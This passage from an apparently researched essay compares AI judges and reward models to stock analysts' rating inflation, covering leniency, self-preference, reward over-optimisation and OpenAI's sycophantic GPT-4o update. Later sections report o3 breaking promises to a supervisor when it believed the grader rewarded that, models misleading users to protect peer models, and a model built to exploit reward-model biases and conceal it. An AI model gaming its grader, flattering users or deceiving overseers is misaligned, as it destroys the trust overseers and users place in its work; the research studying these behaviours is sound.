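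Some supervisors also learned that the worker would be paid $1 plus a bonus of $2 multiplied by the rating and divided by 100. They gave ratings 9.7 points higher for the same result, which was worth about 19 cents to the worker. A worker with an average result on the visible page would get a rating of about 43 without the bonus and 52 with it. Without the bonus, human ratings were about right on average. These supervisors gained nothing from being generous, so this is a simple kind of relational pressure, a concern for how the rating affects the worker.

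Rilke and Sliwka gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the same information and instructions. Telling it explicitly that the bonus depended on its ratings changed them by −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.1. This experiment also lacked a neutral notice, but that matters less here than in the shutdown experiment because there was no clear effect to explain.

The task left little room for tact, though. GPT-5-mini's ratings almost exactly follow a formula:

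rating = 42.5 + 0.525 × (percentage right on the visible page − 42.5)

Here 42.5 is the average result of all workers. A worker who got 3 of the 10 images right would receive about 36, since one bad page is partly bad luck. This is the pull towards a centre described earlier, with the right centre and very nearly the right slope. If a model treats the rating as a calculation, the sentence about pay is irrelevant.

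The same model was lenient when standards were vague, even though nothing depended on its ratings. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five levels of quality and then, in separate prompts, rate them from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". Applications written to be in the worst fifth mostly got a 2 or a 3 out of 5. GPT-5-mini may have written applications that weren't bad enough, or favored its own style. But the ratings' effect on the applicants can't be the reason, since the applicants didn't exist.

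### Why the two experiments disagree

The clearest difference is that a borderline answer about chemicals has no agreed label, while the typing results and the average give a definite best estimate. A judge might go easier only when it has to use its discretion. But the human supervisors had the same clear evidence as GPT-5-mini and still inflated their ratings, so clear evidence alone doesn't prevent inflation. It may do so only for a rater that can do the calculation accurately. Even without the bonus, the human ratings were much further from the workers' true results than GPT-5-mini's ratings were.

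The judges also differed. The three in the shutdown experiment are older than GPT-5-mini, and training may have made them more sensitive to such notices. The stakes differed too, since permanent shutdown is more serious than losing a few cents. But the shutdown experiment gives little reason to think that higher stakes produce more leniency, because retraining had a larger effect than shutdown.

Another possibility is that models care about other models but not about human workers. In simulated office tasks, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that eight models would mislead users or take other unauthorised steps to protect another model, but *Peer preservation in LLMs: a replication and deep dive* found that evaluations were biased about as much towards a human employee as towards an AI peer.

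For ordinary grading, the bonus experiment is more convincing than the shutdown experiment, although it covers only one model and one task. Its estimate is precise, and the human supervisors' ratings show that the bonus was large enough to affect a rater who cared about it. The shutdown experiment found a small average change, which an irrelevant notice might also have produced. Researchers could test whether vague standards make the difference by asking GPT-5-mini to rate essays with no agreed mark, telling it either that a student's scholarship depends on the result or that the essays were collected on a Tuesday.

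### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge is most closely tied to its own work. Self-preference means rating that work more highly than it deserves. It's hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown in random order and without names. All eight favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, but the gap varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, where 1 is best, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. For the smaller of two Qwen models, the gap was only 0.3 positions.

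Claude Opus 5 had a difference of 0.97, which could hardly have been larger because the other judges already placed its answers second on average and Opus nearly always placed them first.

A judge can prefer its own answers without being lenient towards them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers because it marked those down even more. Averaged over the eight models, so that differences in severity cancel out, judges scored their own answers 0.17 points higher than the other judges did, a modest leniency of about 3% of the scale.

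The judges favoured their own answers even without the models' names. When Ansari and colleagues added the names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so hiding the names would not have reduced it. If self-preference depended on the judges recognising their own answers, adding the names should have increased it, at least for models that couldn't otherwise recognise their own writing.

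A shared taste is a likelier explanation. The same training shapes how a model writes and what it considers good writing, so a model that writes long, cautious answers may also reward them. Length clearly affected these judges' rankings, since an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.3 places higher on average. In the terms used for analysts, this would be sincere overrating rather than shading. A judge might also be right when it disagrees with the other seven about its own answers. Ansari and colleagues hadn't completed their check against physicians' opinions, so their measure can't show who is mistaken.

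Self-preference isn't universal, either. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models scored every answer, and Yang and colleagues paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and the one paired with it, twice, with the order reversed the second time. Yang and colleagues measured self-preference as how often a model chose its own answer both times, minus how often it chose a given answer both times when judging between two other models' answers.

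Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash, from the Chinese company Meituan, consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for answers by others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose its own in only 19%, compared with 42% for answers by others. On average, the 20 models favoured their own answers by less than 2 percentage points. More capable models were no fairer than weaker ones.

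Yang and colleagues subtract the second figure to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but the subtraction doesn't remove them. In a pair of answers by other models, either answer can be the one they count, so the figure is half the share of pairs in which the judge chose consistently. Subtracting it corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but a judge that favours long answers and writes them would still appear to favour itself. A judge that favours a style it doesn't write in would appear to disfavour itself, which may be what happened with the nine.

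Poor judgment can also look like self-preference. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a treaty was signed in 1815 and gives that date in its answer. As a judge, it will prefer its own answer to a correct one, but it would also prefer any other model's answer with the same mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counting only the difference as self-preference. Similarly, reviewers who used AI seemed to favour AI-written papers, but they were mostly being lenient towards weak papers.

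### Names and earlier scores

Judges may also respond to the reputation of the model they are rating. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. Showing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered those of others. This looks more like an effect of reputation than of a general sympathy for fellow models, which would have raised all the scores.

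Most of the 12 models also gave their own answers higher scores than the other models gave them. Margalit and colleagues do not call this favouritism, because a generous judge gives high scores to everyone, including itself. The models that the others scored lowest tended to be the most generous judges, which would exaggerate the gap between their scores for themselves and the scores they received.

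A judge can also defer to an earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In some prompts they labelled the text as a revised attempt and gave a random number below 4 as its "prior score". Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

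The judges weren't told that the earlier score was random, and a real one would be evidence about the text, so some movement towards it is reasonable. But in a detailed test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the value of the earlier score made almost no difference. The text averaged 5.00 with no earlier score, and about 4.36 whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Labelling the text as a revision was alone enough to lower the average to 4.80. GPT-4.1 seems to have responded more to the mention of a failed earlier attempt, or to the extra lines in the prompt, than to the number. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test a prompt with an irrelevant number, so they can't separate these two explanations.

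Warning the judge to ignore the earlier score had mixed results. In a test on one summary, GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.43 points without the warning, 0.46 with it, and 0.63 when the model was asked to reason step by step. GPT-4.1 also sorted business messages into three categories after being shown a wrong label as the earlier verdict. The wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but only to 74% when the warning was included.

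All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would make judges lenient. It does show that deference can lower scores as well as raise them. Hu and Zhao found something similar when they put false ratings into analysts' reports and GPT-5.1 often repeated them. A few lines about an earlier attempt, which mentioned no consequences for anyone, changed Claude's pass rate by far more than the threat of shutdown changed the average share of unsafe verdicts.

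### Self-interest, tact or wording

Suppose that a notice about consequences does make a judge more lenient. The judge could have an interest of its own, such as keeping other models in use. It would then resemble the analyst in Crawford and Sobel's model, who wants readers to believe something other than the truth. It could instead be imitating human tact, because it learned from texts in which people soften bad news when someone's job is at risk. Or the extra words could have shifted the score without the judge responding to their meaning in either of these ways. These explanations predict different results:

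| Change to the prompt | Self-interest | Imitated tact | Sensitivity to wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten shutdown instead of retraining | More leniency | More leniency | Either direction | Less leniency |
| Make a worker's pay depend on the rating | No change | Higher rating | Either direction | No change |
| Show which answer is the judge's own | More self-preference | Less, out of modesty | Either direction | Slightly less |
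| Add an irrelevant notice | No change | No change | A shift of similar size | Not tested |

The shutdown and named-answer results are evidence against self-interest as an explanation for inflated scores. The bonus experiment isn't, because a model could want to protect other models and still be indifferent to a worker's pay. That experiment is only weak evidence against tact, because the task was mostly arithmetic.

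Sensitivity to wording is compatible with every result in the table, partly because it predicts so little. But it also has independent support. For example, Li and colleagues found that scores shifted when they reordered a rubric's levels. Self-interest or tact therefore has to explain more than the shift that an irrelevant change would cause.

Tact may still explain lenient scores for work without clear standards. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught judges to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. A related habit is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Here the pressure comes from the person asking for the score, who may also be the author of the work. The shutdown and bonus experiments included no such person. Their judges answered an impersonal request, while an analyst knows that the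 company's managers, the bank and the shareholders will read the rating. A student who asks a chatbot to grade an essay and adds "I worked really hard on this" puts the chatbot in a position closer to the analyst's.

Rilke and Sliwka offer a related explanation for GPT-5-mini's leniency towards chief executives, most of whom it rated 3 out of 5 and almost none 1. Public writing about business leaders tends to be positive and to avoid harsh verdicts, so a model trained on it may learn to treat a moderately good rating as normal. Removing names and consequences from the prompt would not lower such a judge's scores.

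## How training pushes judges and reward models towards approval

If a judge is lenient even when its prompt contains no names or consequences, the likely cause is training pressure from the data and rewards used to make it. Developers usually first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. They then tune the model with examples of good answers and with methods that make the answers people prefer more likely. Either stage could make a judge generous. A model might also produce some numbers more readily than others, whatever it is grading.

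### Polite text and human approval

Rilke and Sliwka suggested that GPT-5-mini learned to be lenient from polite human writing. If judges generally learn leniency this way, base models should already be lenient. If the leniency comes from tuning on human approval instead, it should appear only in the tuned versions.

In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of four small open models. Each model scored each machine translation from 0 to 9 ten times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The base models' scores varied widely, while the tuned models' scores clustered around 8. The tuned models' scores had much the same distribution for several language pairs, even though the distributions of human scores differed, so an 8 can't have been right for all of them.

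This may not show that tuning causes leniency, because base models are bad at following instructions and their scores may have been close to random. Random digits from 0 to 9 average about 4.5, so a base model could seem stricter than its tuned version even if it had learned politeness from its training text.

The bunching didn't appear in every comparison either. Sato and colleagues measured it by kurtosis, which is high when most scores are nearly the same and a few lie far away. In their tables, kurtosis rose after tuning in all 12 comparisons where models scored grammar corrections, but in only 15 of the 28 where they scored translations. Most of those 15 involved Gemma or Mistral models.

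Tuning usually made the models better judges, raising their correlation with human scores in 32 of the 40 comparisons. The clearest exception was Gemma on English-to-German translations, where the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.08 as Gemma came to give the translations nearly identical scores.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of human approval, because tuning includes learning from examples as well as from preferences. A cleaner test would take a model that has already learned from examples and compare the scores it gives before and after it learns from preferences. Both versions could follow the prompt, so a rise in scores would be better evidence that approval was responsible.

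Tuning on approval might also affect what a judge rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that judges of computer code gave too much credit for tidy names, clean structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that matter only when the code runs. In an early prototype, an automatic optimiser meant to bring a judge's ratings closer to reference scores replaced the judge's whole rubric with placeholder text. The judge then returned no usable ratings, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a 3 was closer to the typical reference score than the judge's 4s and 5s.

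The judge had therefore probably been too generous, but the evidence is weak because the improvement was tiny and the reference scores for 39 of the benchmark's 54 code repositories came from another model, which Wahi had calibrated against human ratings.

### Preferences for particular numbers

A judge might give many 8s simply because it tends to produce the digit 8. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn tested this in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) by asking five small open models for random numbers. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. Llama 3.1 and Prometheus, a model built for grading, favoured the highest numbers, but Gemma 2 favoured both the highest and the lowest, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral often favoured 1. These biases changed considerably when the prompt included grading instructions, so they aren't fixed across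 tasks.

Asato and colleagues then had the models grade texts and lowered the probability of the numbers each model overproduced. If those preferences had distorted the grades, the correction should have brought the grades closer to human ratings. When the models rated how similar two sentences were, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of this gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose from 0.75 to 0.78.

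The correction did little to improve ratings of how helpful a chatbot's answers were. On a scale from 0 to 4, human raters gave a 4 most often, but four of the five models gave most answers a 3. The models had shown little preference for 3 when asked for random numbers, so a preference for the digit can't explain those scores, and the correction made a 3 even more likely.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that a judge may favour a level of quality, such as "good but not perfect", and not just a particular digit. One of their judges favoured a 4, but relabelling the scores didn't fundamentally change most judges' overall score distributions.

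In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed a five-point scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor, then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back. They also ran the ordinary scale twice to see how often a judge agreed with itself. GPT-5.4 gave summaries the same score 86% of the time on the repeat run and 82% on the reversed scale. For Gemma 4, the figures were 98% and 81%. Reversal reduced agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

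These results show that the numbering affects scores, but not that it raises them. A researcher could test this by converting the reversed scores to the ordinary scale and comparing the two averages. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, and a preference for high numbers adds half a point. The judge would give it 3.5 on the ordinary scale and 3.5 on the reversed one, which converts to 2.5. A judge that overrated the essay's quality by half a point would give it 3.5 and then 2.5, which converts to 3.5. A preference for high numbers would therefore create a gap between the averages, while leniency about quality would raise both. Kim and colleagues counted matching scores, which can't distinguish a preference for high numbers from leniency.

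A preference for certain numbers can make some judges lenient, especially weak ones, but it can also make judges severe. The evidence that tuning makes judges lenient is more suggestive, though nobody has yet separated the effect of training on human approval from the effects of the rest of tuning.

### Why a reward model has no zero

Reward models learn only from differences between scores. Developers usually train them with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other:

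P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If we add 100 to both scores, the prediction is still 73%, so we can't tell from people's choices whether the scores should be near 1 or near 101.

The constant can even differ between questions, because each comparison uses two answers to the same question. A poem that scores 5 may therefore be worse than a proof that scores 2.

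A reward model can therefore be called lenient or severe only once someone has chosen a zero point for its scores. For example, a developer could take the average score of several trusted human answers and subtract it from the score of each new answer to the same question. A positive result would then mean that the model scored the new answer above the average of the human answers, and people could check whether it deserved that. Training doesn't need a zero point, and some methods cancel any constant added to the scores by subtracting the average score of a group of answers to the same question.

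Scale compression is meaningful for reward models because the size of the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 2 points predicts that they will choose it 88% of the time. If people choose it that often but the model gives a gap of only 1 point, the model has compressed the difference.

Uneven inflation, such as a bonus for flattering, long or confident answers, can come directly from people's choices. Suppose people choose a correct answer over a wrong one written in the same way 70% of the time. By the formula, correctness is worth 0.85 points. Suppose they also choose a flattering answer over an equally correct plain one 60% of the time, which makes flattery worth 0.41 points, and that length and confidence are each worth 0.41 points too.

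A plain correct answer then gets 0.85 points, while a wrong answer that is flattering, long and confident gets 1.22. If the effects add up, people will choose the wrong answer 59% of the time. The reward model has correctly predicted their approval, which is a poor guide to quality. The effects might not add up, though, since a reader may grow suspicious of an answer that is both long and flattering.

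There is some experimental evidence of this problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites earlier research in which both people and the models trained on their preferences favoured convincingly written answers over correct ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes excessive length, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways for a model to raise its score. A developer who corrects only for length may therefore still reward the other two.

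### The best of 16 answers

Scores can also be too high when the reward model favours no class of answer. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer has an expected score of 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so the chosen answer's expected quality is half of that, 1.25, and its score is too high by the same amount on average.

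The excess is a selection effect, like the one that arises when analysts stop covering companies they think badly of. It occurs even though nobody has deliberately biased a score and the errors average zero over all possible answers. The developer can detect it by having a second reward model score the chosen answer. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its score will average 1.25.

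Choosing from 16 answers was still worthwhile, since a single answer would have had an expected quality of 0. With 100 answers, the expected score would be 3.55 and the expected quality 1.77. As long as the errors are of this ordinary kind, choosing from more answers improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation begins when raising the score further makes the work worse. This can happen if a reward model makes a rare but large error. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a kind of flattery that always earns a score of 10, although the answer's true quality is −3. The other 99 are as before. The table shows the expected score and quality of the answer the developer keeps.

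| Answers to choose from | Score, ordinary errors | Quality, ordinary errors | Score, with the rare error | Quality, with the rare error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.79 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.61 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.64 | −1.25 |

The chance that at least one answer is flattering is 15% with 16 answers and 63% with 100. The score keeps rising down the column, while the quality rises and then falls. A developer who tested the reward model on a few dozen random answers might miss the error, but a search for high scores is likely to find it.

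In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, who would have been expensive to use at every stage. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then searched for answers that those imitations scored highly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose with the square root of a measure of how far the language model had moved from its starting point, and later fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurred both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers chose the best of many answers.

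*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the gold model was artificial, and developers rarely have an evaluator they can treat as the truth. Later researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But quality doesn't always follow this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work that distinguishes four cases, in which quality improves throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the answers that the search finds.

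A reward model that does well in tests may still be a poor guide in training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score consistently did better on test questions than versions that gave only a verdict. That advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used these reward models to train language models. As training goes on, it produces more answers chosen for their high scores, unlike the ordinary answers in the tests.

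*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a small example from legal reasoning. After training, a model's answers were longer, contained more citations and jargon, and avoided committing to a conclusion. Many filled the space allowed, and the share in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for all of the fall in accuracy. The model may still have been able to answer the questions, since it was slightly more accurate on the few where it gave a usable answer. Training also raised a score that the researchers had designed to detect such behaviour, so the score didn't reveal it.

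Over-optimisation can happen without changing a model. In Wahi's work, an optimiser that only rewrote prompts raised the share of explanations matching those of human reviewers from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to *Optimizing the Score*, the new prompt did this by imitating the reviewers' vocabulary, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Answers that become more convincing but not more correct

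Zhou tested what happens when a model learns from its own judgments. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions and then judged them without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to make the answers it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected. Zhou used solutions only to check the results, on 1,319 other questions.

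The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so inflation must be small when the model makes few mistakes. When the model could reason first, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points.

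Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, training could have made it either a more lenient judge or a more persuasive writer. To tell which, Zhou had the original version judge wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. Because the judge was the same, the answers must have become more convincing.

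They also convinced judges not used in the training. On the full set of questions, a Llama model's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so length doesn't explain the increase.

Zhou repeated the training with one change, rewarding answers that matched the solution instead of answers the judge accepted. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

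The judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, yet it accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers even when prompted to work out the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. Unlike the judges in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, which lacked the solution, this one could find it but apparently didn't use it once it was shown a plausible answer.

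This kind of inflation is common but doesn't always happen. When Zhou ran the same experiment five times with a Gemma model, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

Zhou also showed that the wording of a judge's prompt can determine whether its errors are generous or harsh. Another small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and various judges chose the best program for each problem. When the model judged its own programs, choosing from 16 instead of one raised the share of chosen programs that it passed from about 47% to 88%, but the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

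The table shows how far the judges' pass rates for the chosen programs were above or below the share that worked, in percentage points.

| Judge | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +52 | +64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −11 | +72 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −9 | +16 |

The programs were the same under both prompts, so the wording alone made Llama and Ministral lenient instead of severe. But neither prompt made Llama a useful judge. In a related test, Llama passed 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones with the strict prompt, which gives a slope of about 0.10 by the earlier formula. With the lenient prompt, it passed 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones, a slope of about 0.05. Asking such a judge to be stricter changes the average score but adds almost no information.

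### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

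The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

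The trial with users was a poor check for flattery because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users like flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it. The experts' impressions were less systematic, but the experts were looking for something other than immediate approval.

The episode shows that flattery can get through both training and testing at a large company. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the new reward.

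### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can learn to write flattering answers without knowing that they are scored. More worryingly, it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

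Højmark and colleagues separated what the grader rewards from what the developer wants by changing what a model believed about each. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and made two copies of each version. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned that the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, in a task it could complete only by using that tool.

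| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers. Behaviour changed much less during training when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

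Some versions mentioned the grader in their written reasoning. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model gave an even number.

The strength of the trend varied between tests, and versions without safety training may behave differently from the models OpenAI releases. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

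Developers can also create this behaviour on purpose. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and hides that it does so, so that others could practise detecting it. Their work proves that such a model is possible, and the o3 results suggest that something similar can develop during training that wasn't meant to produce it.

### How this differs from companies courting analysts

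For both stock analysts and AI graders, pressure on the rating comes from the side that gains from a high one. Companies guide analysts' forecasts down to levels the companies can beat, and some give more attention to analysts who recommend their shares. Training moves a language model towards whatever its grader scores highly.

An analyst who gives in to a company publishes a better rating for the same facts. A reward model, by contrast, gains nothing from the language model it scores. If developers leave the reward model unchanged during training, it will give the same answer the same score at the end as at the beginning, so any rise in scores comes from changes in the language model's answers. A closer parallel is a company that postpones repairs to report a higher profit, after which an analyst may raise the rating in good faith.

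Hiding the company's name would protect a rater from the company's attempts to influence them, but not from misleading accounts. The postponed repairs would still raise the profit in anonymous accounts, just as a convincing wrong answer remains convincing when the judge doesn't know who wrote it.

Companies and models may also differ in intent. A company's managers know they want a good rating, but a training algorithm will reinforce flattering answers even if the model has no concept of a grader. The late version of o3 was more like the managers, because its behaviour depended on what it believed the grader wanted.

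A language model in training also gets far more attempts at a high rating than a company does. A company reports its earnings four times a year, so an analyst's odd preference for some accounting detail may never matter. The model can produce millions of scored answers, so even an error that inflates the score of one answer in 100,000 will come up many times, and each time the training algorithm will make similar answers more likely.

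## Forced distributions and side-by-side rating

Reformers can act on ratings directly, whatever pushes raters towards high marks. US brokers changed their ratings in three ways after 2000. From 2002 they had to publish the percentages of their ratings that were buys, holds and sells. Around the same time, many of them cut their scales from five categories to three. In 2008 Merrill Lynch imposed a forced distribution, with a quota for each category. Of these reforms, only the quota forces raters to give low ratings, since publishing the percentages leaves every rating unchanged and using fewer categories makes ratings coarser.

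### Publishing the distribution

The disclosure rule took effect on July 9, 2002. Brokers also had to print a price chart marked with the dates of their past ratings, and to use labels in their plain meaning, so that "hold" could no longer be a hint to sell (Madureira, 2004, *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*). As a current example, UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* shows that in the fourth quarter of 2025 the bank rated 52% of the companies it covered "buy", 41% "neutral" and 7% "sell". It had provided investment banking services to 24%, 22% and 25% of the companies in those groups, respectively, so its banking clients weren't disproportionately rated "buy".

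Investors can use the published percentages to judge how strong a recommendation a "buy" is. Suppose company quality follows a normal distribution and two brokers are equally good at ranking companies. The strict broker rates the best 42% "buy", which was the industry's figure in June 2003. The generous one rates the best 74% "buy", as the industry did in 2000. The table shows the average quality of each group, in standard deviations above or below the average company.

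| | Rated "buy" | Rated "hold" or "sell" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict broker (42% buys) | +0.93 | −0.67 |
| Generous broker (74% buys) | +0.44 | −1.25 |

A "buy" from a generous broker is weaker good news than one from a strict broker, and any lower rating is worse news. Barber and colleagues found this pattern in stock returns. Upgrades to "buy" by the brokers with the fewest buys beat those by the brokers with the most by 0.50 percentage points a month, or about 6 points a year. Downgrades to "hold" or "sell" were more profitable to follow when they came from the brokers with the most buys, by 0.46 points a month.

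An AI judge's score distribution is useful in the same way. The judge in *DKL* gave a 10 to about 70% of question-and-answer pairs, so a 10 meant only that the judge didn't place the pair in roughly the bottom 30%. We can't tell from the percentage whether the pairs that got a 10 deserved it.

It is less clear that publication made analysts stricter. Barber and colleagues attribute the fall in buys at least partly to the disclosure rule, although the fall began two years before it. Sell ratings rose later, from only 2.7% of the total in mid-2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill to Simplify Stock Ratings, Revamp Analysts' Pay*, to 17% a year later. But in that year many brokers also changed their scales, and ten of them settled with regulators, so the timing doesn't show that disclosure caused the rise. *The Impact of NASD Rule 2711 and NYSE Rule 472* (Dong and Hu, 2016) cites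 a 2009 study by Kadan and colleagues that also found fewer optimistic and more pessimistic ratings after the reforms.

The rise in sells from 2% to 17% overstates how far analysts changed their minds, because part of it was relabeling. Before the rules, brokers often gave a "hold" to companies they thought poorly of, and Madureira found that share prices reacted to holds as bad news. After the rules, investors treated only a "sell" from the ten settling brokers as bad news, while holds from other brokers still seemed to be disguised sells. Investors also largely ignored the new pessimistic ratings that the ten brokers issued while switching scales, as one would expect if the brokers' opinions hadn't changed.

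Dong and Hu report that after the rules, analysts also became more likely to issue sells and downgrades at weekends, when fewer investors are paying attention. Prestigious analysts, whose ratings move prices most, did this more than others. Prices reacted only partly to the weekend ratings at first and then kept drifting, so investors seem to have missed some of the news. Analysts who tended to publish bad news at weekends later made more accurate forecasts. Managers may have given them information in return for their discretion, but they could also simply have been better analysts.

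### Three categories instead of five

Merrill Lynch replaced its five-category scale with a four-category one in December 2001 and announced a three-category scale the following summer. Its old ratings were codes such as "D-3-1-7", which meant that a stock was highly volatile, neutral for the next 12 months, and a strong buy over three to five years, with a secure dividend.

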